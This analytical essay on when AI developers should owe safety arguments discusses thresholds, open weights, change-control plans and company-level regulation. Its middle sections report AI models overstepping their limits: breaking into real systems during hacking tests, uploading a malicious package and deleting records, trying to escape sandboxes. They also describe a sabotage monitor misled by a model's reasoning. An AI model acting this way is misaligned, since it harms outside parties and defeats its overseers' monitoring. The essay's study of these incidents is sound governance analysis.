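Developers update their models often, and few updates justify writing a new argument from scratch. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The company can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

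Under this rule, Anthropic compares a new model with the models it has analyzed, not with the latest version. This is a sensible safeguard against gradual change. If five updates each add a little, the fifth may be significantly more capable than the last analyzed model even though it is barely better than the fourth. But Anthropic decides what "significantly" means, and on release only a gain in capability triggers the rule, so a version that is no more capable but refuses less often would not trigger it.

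Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. Because these reports appear every three to six months, readers might not learn of a weaker filter until months after customers began using the model with it.

A change in safeguards should trigger a new argument even when the underlying model stays the same. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so one set of capability tests can serve both. But an argument that Fable's filters stop attackers cannot be reused for Mythos, where the argument has to rest on who can use the model.

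The EU has a clearer rule for arguments that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts such an argument, the developer must notify it again when any of the facts behind that decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. A similar condition would be useful in any safety argument, because the developer would have to list in advance the facts the argument depends on.

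### Who answers for an open-weight model

When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, the developer still holds the weights and can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and shut it down. The Commission regards control of the weights as a possible factor in deciding who made the modification, so the original developer may remain responsible for these models.

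Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls who modifies the model. Anterola and colleagues allow for more harm from open weights than from a public API because people can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its protections and build it into autonomous tools. They can do this without the developer's permission, and many will have no company or budget to support a safety argument and no intention of writing one.

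The EU's rules leave a gap for small modifications. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such changes would affect the risk. This implies that the original developer should account for smaller, foreseeable changes, such as someone stripping the safeguards from a public model. But in the earlier example, the person who does this with 10 million tokens is far below the one-third limit and would ordinarily have no duties under the rules, so no argument covers the stripped version unless the original developer's does.

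If an original developer outside Europe clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. That company would then have to argue for the safety of a model it did not train and may know little about.

Before releasing the weights, the developer should ideally make the argument about the worst foreseeable version of the model. It can't rely on refusals or filters, since users can remove them, so it has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after determined fine-tuning. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model still did not reach the High threshold in either.

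This is much stronger evidence than tests of the unmodified model would have been, but it still reflects the fine-tuning methods, tools and stronger models available for distillation at the time. The developer can't withdraw the weights if those methods, tools or models improve, so an argument for an open-weight model needs a larger safety margin than one for a model behind an API.

One objection is that this standard could keep useful models closed, when researchers and small companies rely on open weights. A developer can't test every possible modification, but it doesn't have to, because if a well-funded team tries to produce a dangerous version and fails by a wide margin, most other modifiers are likely to fail too.

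### Approving changes in advance

American regulators of medical devices have a way to avoid a new review for every update. Congress authorized it in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance for devices that use AI two years later. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. The plan has three parts:

1. **The modifications:** a specific list of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
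2. **The protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and introduce the update, including the scores the new version must reach.
3. **The impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. Each retrained version would have to detect at least as many cases as the authorized one. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumors as well, would generally need a new application. Nuclear operators also screen their own changes, but against general criteria, whereas the FDA sees the specific changes beforehand.

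Under the EU's AI Act, when a high-risk AI system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether a similar approach could work for general-purpose models. They knew of no technique that could limit in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behavior, and doubted that one would appear soon.

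An FDA-style plan doesn't need such a technique, because the manufacturer tests each update after making it. A frontier developer could likewise agree with a reviewer that its old argument covers routine fine-tuning for better programming or fewer factual errors. The developer would have to keep the same filters and repeat the original danger tests on each version with the same elicitation effort. A score above an early-warning threshold, a new tool or a much larger training run would fall outside the plan and require a new argument.

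Advance approval of updates is harder to justify for frontier models than for medical devices, mainly because the tests are weaker. A device that reads brain scans can be tested on scans with known diagnoses, which is almost exactly the task it will perform, while tests of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities are substitutes for harms that nobody can safely stage. A medical device also has one intended use, but an update that makes a general-purpose model better at programming may also make it better at hacking. Advance approval therefore suits small updates to a model well below a threshold, where a slightly larger gain in capability than expected would do little harm. It also binds only the company that submitted the plan, so it could not cover what others do with downloaded weights.

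## Which hazards do thresholds miss?

A capability threshold works only if somebody has listed the hazard and the danger comes mainly from what one model can do. Several problems that developers faced in 2026 did not meet these conditions. Some had no threshold, and some arose from a model's behavior or surroundings. Other hazards build up from many small contributions. A threshold can also fail to trigger if testers do not elicit a model's full capabilities or if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

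### Hazards that have no threshold

Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 whose developers had different rules on hacking. OpenAI's framework had a High threshold, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so Claude Mythos Preview could not cross one, although it did better on AISI's simulated corporate network:

| | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
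|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on the network | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Company threshold for hacking | High, crossed | None |
| Response | Safeguards and a Trusted Access program | Access for selected organizations only |
| Did the company's policy require a response? | Yes | No |

With only ten attempts per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six if the two models were equally good. AISI had also reported only 3 successes in 10 attempts for Mythos Preview in April, before it recorded 6 in a later round. But Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles and wrote five new exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High.

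Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, but it still kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers with safeguards. Anthropic was under no obligation to do this, and it could have released the model to everyone without breaking a rule on hacking.

Anthropic's 2025 policy acknowledged that sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left the threshold and safeguards to be defined later. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the subject. Williams and Freund note that hacking had never been a formal category, that the same revision also removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic did not explain either change. They suggest that the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

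Companies also disagree about which hazards should have a threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it to other rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Even when two companies cover the same hazard, a model may cross one company's threshold but not the other's. OpenAI's High level for hacking depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model's help would add.

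A threshold can also cover a hazard that nobody tests for. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It expects AI systems to be strongest there, and faster AI research would soon speed up the other fields. This priority is sensible for a general-purpose model, but the evaluations could miss a model that is unusually good at designing weapons.

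### When the danger lies in behavior

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that stop customers from using them for hacking.

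- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated organization's system but stopped when it realized that the system was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped only about 5 percent of the time.
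- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had failed to abort its task.

Anthropic faulted the models for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and for continuing the task when this could do harm. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. A hacking threshold would have shown that these models could break into a company, which Anthropic already knew, but not that they would do so without anyone intending it.

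Models have also taken unauthorized actions without an error in the setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 did so while it had internet access by design. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the model reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

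Anthropic then built simulations to see how often its models would behave like this. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted targets. In another, the model could not finish an ordinary programming task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs in which it tried to leave the sandbox |
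|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table and never tried to leave the sandbox, while the much weaker Sonnet 4.6 tried most often. No capability threshold would separate the reckless models here from the careful ones. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and some models correctly dismissed the hacking exercise as fake.

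Part of the difference seems to come from a choice in training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded only stopping when the model met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose it, which the company now calls a mistake. A capability test could hardly have revealed the problem, and the behavioral tests did little better, showing only a small decline within the usual variation between training runs. A threshold for recklessness would therefore probably not have stopped the release either.

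Anthropic found three of the break-ins by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. It reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found the fourth in August while gathering material for METR.

### Capability or usage

Anthropic's policy heads its list "Capability or usage threshold" because a threshold can depend on how AI systems are used as well as on what they can do. The entry for misaligned AI requires only a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and otherwise depends on how heavily people rely on the systems and how much access the systems have to sensitive assets.

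According to Anthropic's February Risk Report, serious sabotage is very unlikely if AI models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review everything they produce, but it becomes highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. A company can move a long way from the first situation towards the second without training a new model, by letting an existing one approve changes that employees used to check. Unlike a gain in capability, this change can be reversed by restoring the checks.

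A usage threshold therefore tracks this hazard more closely than any test score does. But the policy gives no figures for how much reliance or access is too much. Its clearest rule is that a Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Companies could measure usage more precisely. In February, Anthropic reported that most employees who used its programming tool, Claude Code, let it change code without asking permission each time. It also reported that for more than 90 percent of staff, an AI supervisor checked at least 10 percent of the tool's edits and commands. A threshold could specify how much unreviewed work is acceptable, and an auditor could use company logs to check whether the company had exceeded it.

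The usage threshold would still not have covered the break-ins. It concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and it applies to systems people already rely on. The models in the tests had no trusted role at the companies they attacked. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic nonetheless cited the incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

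### Several moderate abilities together

Companies usually compare a model's ability in one field with one threshold, but an attack may require several abilities in sequence. Suppose a criminal has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each of five steps. The whole attack then succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If a model raises the chance at every step to 70 percent, the attack succeeds about 17 percent of the time, although no single improvement looks alarming.

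Anterola and colleagues give a similar illustration for an attack that takes control of a whole corporate network. If the chance of spreading through the network rises from 50 to 80 percent and the chance of getting the data out rises from 70 to 95 percent, with the other steps fixed, the chance of overall success rises from about 5 to about 12 percent. These figures are rough because the estimates for the individual steps come from a study of ransomware, a different kind of attack.

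Small gains at several steps may not multiply into a large one if another step remains unlikely to succeed. If a biological attacker has a 1 percent chance of dispersing the agent, perfect planning cannot raise the overall chance of success above 1 percent. But an attacker may have several ways to complete a difficult step. With three independent ways to obtain a pathogen, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent. Anterola and colleagues point out that a risk model that includes only one route will therefore underestimate the danger.

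A test of a whole attack, such as AISI's simulated network, catches combinations of capabilities within one field but may miss combinations across fields. In the GitHub incident, Mythos 5 reportedly combined hacking with social pressure on a person. A company that tests for the two separately could find neither score worrying.

An attacker can also combine models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a well-protected leading model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. Together, the models produced hacking scripts and vulnerable code much more often than either could alone. Neither developer would have found the problem by testing only its own model.

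### Many copies and many users

A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous when many copies of it are run. If one copy has a 1 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in a program, ten test runs will find nothing about 90 percent of the time. An attacker who runs 300 copies will find at least one flaw about 95 percent of the time, if the runs are independent. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of coordinated AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They also warn that when AI systems can attack on their own, the number of attacks may depend on the systems' abilities rather than on the number of criminals.

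Copies may also influence one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failure to coordinate, conflict between agents, and collusion against people's interests. These failures can occur even if each agent behaves well by itself, so a developer that tests one copy at a time would miss them.

There is much less evidence of harmful cooperation between real AI agents. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy of a model, and the company found no attempt to coordinate. It built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which a model could come across notes from other agents explaining how to carry out the attack. None of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit loopholes in its tasks attacked in 38 percent of runs. Anthropic is only now adding multi-agent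 settings to its alignment tests.

Ordinary misuse mostly involves models well below the frontier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. All but one of the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and AI mainly added speed and scale. Criminals used these models partly because the public had no access to a Mythos-class model until June, and only behind broad filters after that. But Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found that an attacker's technical sophistication and range of techniques are poor guides to how dangerous the attacker is.

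High-volume crime accounts for most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate for Mythos Preview, but they admit that this follows from how they built their harm model. AI probably also helps defenders most against this kind of crime. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, email fraud and common malware, their estimate of total harm would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion a year.

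The American state laws largely exclude harm spread across many small incidents, because their threshold of $1 billion in damage applies to a single incident. Ten thousand separate thefts of $500,000 each would total $5 billion, but none would meet it.

### Slow social harms

Effects on users' mental health are even harder to tie to a threshold. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure does not show that ChatGPT worsened anyone's mental health. But if an update led the model to respond badly to 1 percent of these users, it would affect 12,000 people a week, and no test of dangerous capabilities would detect the change.

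Researchers have begun to measure such effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed almost 1,000 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger danger. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems gradually replace people in these roles, institutions may have less reason to respond to human interests, even if no model ever disobeys its developer. The argument depends on whether voters and owners would notice the change and keep enough power to correct it, which nobody can yet test.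 If the danger is real, it comes from the combined use of many companies' models, so it could arise without any developer crossing a threshold, and no single developer could write a safety case that covers it.

### The case for a short list

Anthropic defends its short list of risks in an appendix to the February report. It argues that concentrating on a few hazards produces better analysis and stronger safeguards, some of which will also work against other hazards. It prioritizes risks that combine high damage with high likelihood and to which AI clearly adds something new. It also favors risks that give little early warning, because prevention matters more when there may be no time to react.

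By these standards, many slow or familiar harms belong outside the threshold system. Anthropic has separate teams for self-harm, users' delusions, effects on jobs and criminal misuse. Laws can also use triggers other than capability. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This duty depends on the type of product, so it applies however capable the model is. A full safety case for every such hazard would be expensive and might distract staff from the few hazards that could kill thousands of people.

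This defence is persuasive for harms that appear gradually and are someone else's responsibility, but it is weaker for hacking. Anthropic's criteria give lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Less than two months after the report, Anthropic was restricting a model because it could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi accepts that hacking may not be catastrophic enough by itself but finds its exclusion odd, because in practice a developer has to deal with it.

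Other rules cover part of the gap. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, so Anthropic has to justify a model's hacking risk to the AI Office even though its own policy has no threshold for that risk. Anthropic deals with such legal duties in separate documents.

### Would a safety argument find what the threshold missed?

A safety argument can cover more than the hazard that triggered it, depending on its top claim. A developer that must show a release is safe enough also has to explain why it has considered the right hazards, while one that must show only that a model will not help amateurs make known weapons has no reason to discuss anything else.

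Anthropic's Risk Reports mostly take their list of risks from the policy. The February report devotes one section to each of the four risks on that list. It finds that each risk is low and, largely on that basis, concludes that the company's continued development and deployment pass a cost-benefit test for society. That conclusion therefore mostly leaves out hazards that are not on the list.

The same problem can arise inside a single category. In August, Anthropic analyzed misalignment through eight specific pathways, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and included the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient". thezvi disputes this. A developer's success against eight dangers is weak evidence of how it would cope with a ninth if it prepared for those eight specifically. According to thezvi, the August analysis also excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes by AI systems.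 This narrowed the definition of the threat, since the February report had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations.

Safeguards can nevertheless reach beyond the argument that called for them. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra concerned hacking, but it led to alignment tests and close monitoring, which also help against a model that misbehaves by itself. Anthropic checked whether its existing protections would have stopped three of the break-ins, with mixed results:

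- **Filters against hacking by customers** would have blocked all three.
- **A filter for dangerous actions in Claude Code** would have prevented two.
- **A monitor meant mainly to catch sabotage** would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced it that the surroundings were simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

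The monitor designed to catch misaligned behavior did worse on the most serious case than a filter designed to catch malicious customers. A developer cannot assume that a safeguard covers a related hazard without testing it against that hazard.

When a threshold triggers a safety case, a rule can require the developer to search for hazards before writing it. The EU Code requires signatories to do this for systemic risks beyond the four it names. A reviewer could also list hazards before seeing the developer's list, then compare the two. Incidents at other companies can reveal further hazards. Anthropic now includes three scenarios based on the summer's break-ins in its standard pre-release tests, and it expects that other gaps remain. None of these measures helps if no threshold triggers a safety case, as with a popular chatbot whose capabilities are unremarkable.

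## Should the duty depend on thresholds at all?

A developer's duty to make a safety argument could instead depend on a fixed date, the company's size, or a particular event, or it could apply to every model the company makes. These designs avoid some of the difficulty of measuring a model against a threshold. Thresholds may also bind companies less than they appear to. thezvi expects a leading developer to reword a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the developer to take precautions with a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold.

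Anthropic's Model 2 is a good test case for the alternatives. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic did not plan to release the model and was not broadly slowing its development work. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's benchmark index, about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A threshold on the benchmark index would hardly have detected that advance.

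### A report at fixed intervals

A calendar deadline requires no measurement, and a company cannot postpone it by finding that its models are below a threshold. It also covers dangers that grow without a new model, such as when staff give an existing model more access.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to use such models internally between reports still seem reasonable given what it has learned since.

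This design worked fairly well for Model 2. The August report contained an argument about the model's risks even though Anthropic had no plan to release the model and had not found that any model had crossed the automated research threshold. METR, however, thought a crossing was plausible. thezvi had been skeptical of periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. One disclosure concerned AI agents that had access to sensitive resources but ran without monitoring or restrictions.

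The main weakness of a calendar rule is delay. Suppose a report has a coverage date of 1 January and appears on 31 January, and the next one appears on 31 July. A model that staff start using on 2 January would first appear in a report almost seven months later. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February, and the next Risk Report came out in August. Anthropic filled the gap with a separate risk update in April, in which it judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A calendar rule also doesn't require the company to make its argument before the model's first use, so by itself the rule can only inform people about a risk the company has already taken.

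### How closely a Risk Report resembles a safety case

Anthropic's reports grew out of a pilot sabotage report for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Anthropic, 2025), although neither model had crossed the threshold that would have required an affirmative case. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic researcher said that an internal team with access to the same information checked the facts and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

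In August 2026, Anthropic organized the report's section on misalignment around eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not easily plan or do harmful things without leaving signs.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that shows up across many situations, and that Anthropic has somehow missed, is very unlikely.
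4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. It is somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Its list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment into a model is low.

Several claims have sub-claims. Anthropic supports claim 3, for example, with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks the risk down as follows:

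*risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

Anthropic makes a structured argument, gives evidence for each part, and states which models and dates it covers, which is most of what Buhl and colleagues looked for in a safety case. The objective is the weak part, because Anthropic concludes that the risk is "low" but sets no figure above which the argument would fail. Its claims pointed to a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it was less certain than before. That was reasonable, but a reader can't tell how much worse the evidence would have to be for the rating to become "moderate".

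Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment tests miss a dangerous tendency 5 percent of the time and monitoring misses the resulting actions 10 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, both occur 0.5 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model can hide what it is doing, in which case the miss rates rise to 60 percent for the tests and 70 percent for monitoring. The overall chance that both fail is then about 4.7 percent, roughly nine times as high.

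thezvi accepts claim 1 for now but rejects claim 6. If a model had severe misalignment across many situations and Anthropic had not noticed, he argues, Anthropic would probably not have prevented the harm either. A reader can make this kind of objection only because Anthropic set out its reasoning claim by claim. The August report is therefore close to a safety case in form, though it has no pass mark.

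### Duties that depend on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies, not particular models or uses. In its sample wording, the duty falls on anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. California's revenue test is also a company trigger, but a spending test would cover a well-funded start-up that has no sales yet.

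Their case against compute thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet it did better than many larger models at mathematics and programming. They also show that training compute is hard to define. A lawmaker would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the compute used by an AI system that discovered the new model's design. If states decided differently, a model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

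They think capability thresholds have a worse problem. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on these companies to find out what the models can do.

Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, and a company that secretly abolishes an internal check. They add that a developer's models may be dangerous only in combination, for example if a skilled autonomous agent lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons that a much weaker model has. Separate safety arguments for the two models could both be sound without covering the danger of the combination.

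They compare AI companies with banks rather than drug manufacturers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its manufacturer does later. A bank's products, however, can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. A widely used AI model is more like a bank's product because its safety depends on the developer's continuing work against new attacks.

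Under this approach, Anthropic would have been subject to the law long before it trained Model 2, because it spends far more than $1 billion a year. Nobody would have had to decide whether Model 2 was a new model or had crossed a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, including those of models still in training or in storage. Companies would also disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm.

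The words "major" and "substantial" reintroduce a threshold, which the company would presumably apply first. Still, a mistake would matter less than under a model-level trigger, because the regular reports would continue. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not settle how demanding the duties should be, and their framework could support anything from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. A company trigger therefore determines which companies have duties, but not whether those duties include making a safety argument.

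They acknowledge that a developer might split its spending among several companies to keep each one below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with only five to ten firms at the American frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot. This is a good answer to splitting, but a weaker one to developers limiting their spending to stay below the threshold. The banks that grew more slowly below $10 billion in assets were responding to this type of rule.

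The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier, beyond making society more resilient, but think the leading companies would still need special rules. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could concentrate on a few large companies because progress came from ever larger initial training runs, which are expensive and easy to track, and that there was growing evidence this period was ending. A developer that distills a stronger model, or gets more from reinforcement learning, could build something dangerous without reaching the spending threshold.

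### A trial of company-level assessment

METR tested a voluntary version of this approach in early 2026 with its Frontier Risk Report on four companies' internal AI agents. It designed the exercise to be "entity-based rather than model-specific" and repeatable at intervals. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes assessing a company periodically as much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. METR is judging its own project, but its reasoning fits a case like Model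 2, which works inside the company and has no public release to prompt an assessment.

The voluntary terms limited the trial. Any company could have withdrawn silently before it approved the use of its confidential information. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A legal duty could stop companies from withdrawing silently, but it might also make them less willing to share more than the law required.

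### Releases, incidents and internal use

An event, such as a model's release or a serious incident, can trigger the duty without agreement on what the model can do. Everyone can see whether a company has released a model, and a serious incident is evidence of danger even if every earlier test was reassuring.

Release is already the most common trigger, both for published reports and for government intervention. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. But a duty triggered by release would never apply to Model 2. It would also burden companies that sell a model but not those that only use it internally, which might encourage the kind of use that outsiders find hardest to check.

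Incidents can prompt a strong response. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. This followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. But if incidents triggered the duty, it would start only after harm had been done, including for Model 2.

A developer may also fail to notice an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the fourth of the hacking-test break-ins to January 2026, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other cases as serious. A duty triggered by incidents therefore depends on thorough logging and regular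 searches, and a company that keeps poor records would have to make fewer safety arguments.

Large-scale internal use is the best event trigger for Model 2. Google DeepMind already has a rule like this for models that reach its AI research levels, and a law could apply one regardless of a model's capabilities. The law would have to define "large-scale", perhaps by the number of staff using the model, the amount of computation or the share of work that nobody reviews. A company could stay below any of these limits for a while by introducing the model gradually, so it would help to count all use since the model's first day. An inspector could check the total using the company's logs.

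### A short argument for every model

Another option is to require an argument for every model and let its length depend on the danger. The developer of a small translation model might write a page explaining that much more capable models have been freely available for a year without enabling serious harm, while the developer of a frontier model would write a full safety case. Anthropic's recommendation on misaligned AI works like this above its threshold, since the first argument may be simple and rest mainly on what the model cannot do.

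The extra work could be small for a large company. Suppose it produces 40 models and variants a year. If 38 of them need only short arguments that take two days each, and the other two need 500 days of work each, the short arguments add 76 days to 1,000, or less than 8 percent. For a university group or a volunteer who fine-tunes open models, even two days for each variant could be a burden. A regulator would also receive thousands of documents that nobody had time to read. To reduce the load, Anthropic suggests that a developer could write one analysis for a broad category of models, and that whoever decides which developers must write one should try to spare smaller companies.

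This design still needs a trigger, because somebody has to decide when one page is enough. That decision depends on the same tests and elicitation effort as deciding that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic's own policy similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of the measures for automated research.

Using capability to decide how detailed a safety case must be, rather than whether one is required, still has advantages. The developer has to write down why it thinks a short safety case is sufficient, and a reviewer can check that reasoning. The work can also increase gradually with capability, which gives a developer less reason to stop just below a particular level.

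A universal rule would have required a long argument for Model 2, because nobody could plausibly claim that a model stronger than Mythos 5 was too weak to be dangerous. But the rule doesn't say when the argument is due. If it were due only before release, the developer could use Model 2 internally indefinitely. The rule also needs a definition of a new model, one of the difficulties that led Ball and Ramakrishnan to prefer regulating companies.

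### Are safety arguments ready to be a legal duty?

All these designs make sense only if a safety argument is worth requiring. The contrary view is that nobody yet knows how to write or judge a good one for a general-purpose model, so the law should not demand one under any trigger.

Developers' admissions support much of this. Anthropic writes that outside review of its Risk Reports has "no well-established organizations or procedures" and that it is treating such review as an experiment. OpenAI doubts that its training safety cases can be as rigorous as those for aircraft. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February argument about automated research but judged the evidence inadequate. If skilled reviewers with unusual access can disagree with a company about whether an argument works, an official with less skill and access could easily approve a bad argument or reject a good one.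 A law might also keep today's methods in use after better ones are available, and lawyers might remove candid admissions like those thezvi valued in the August report if a court could use them against the company.

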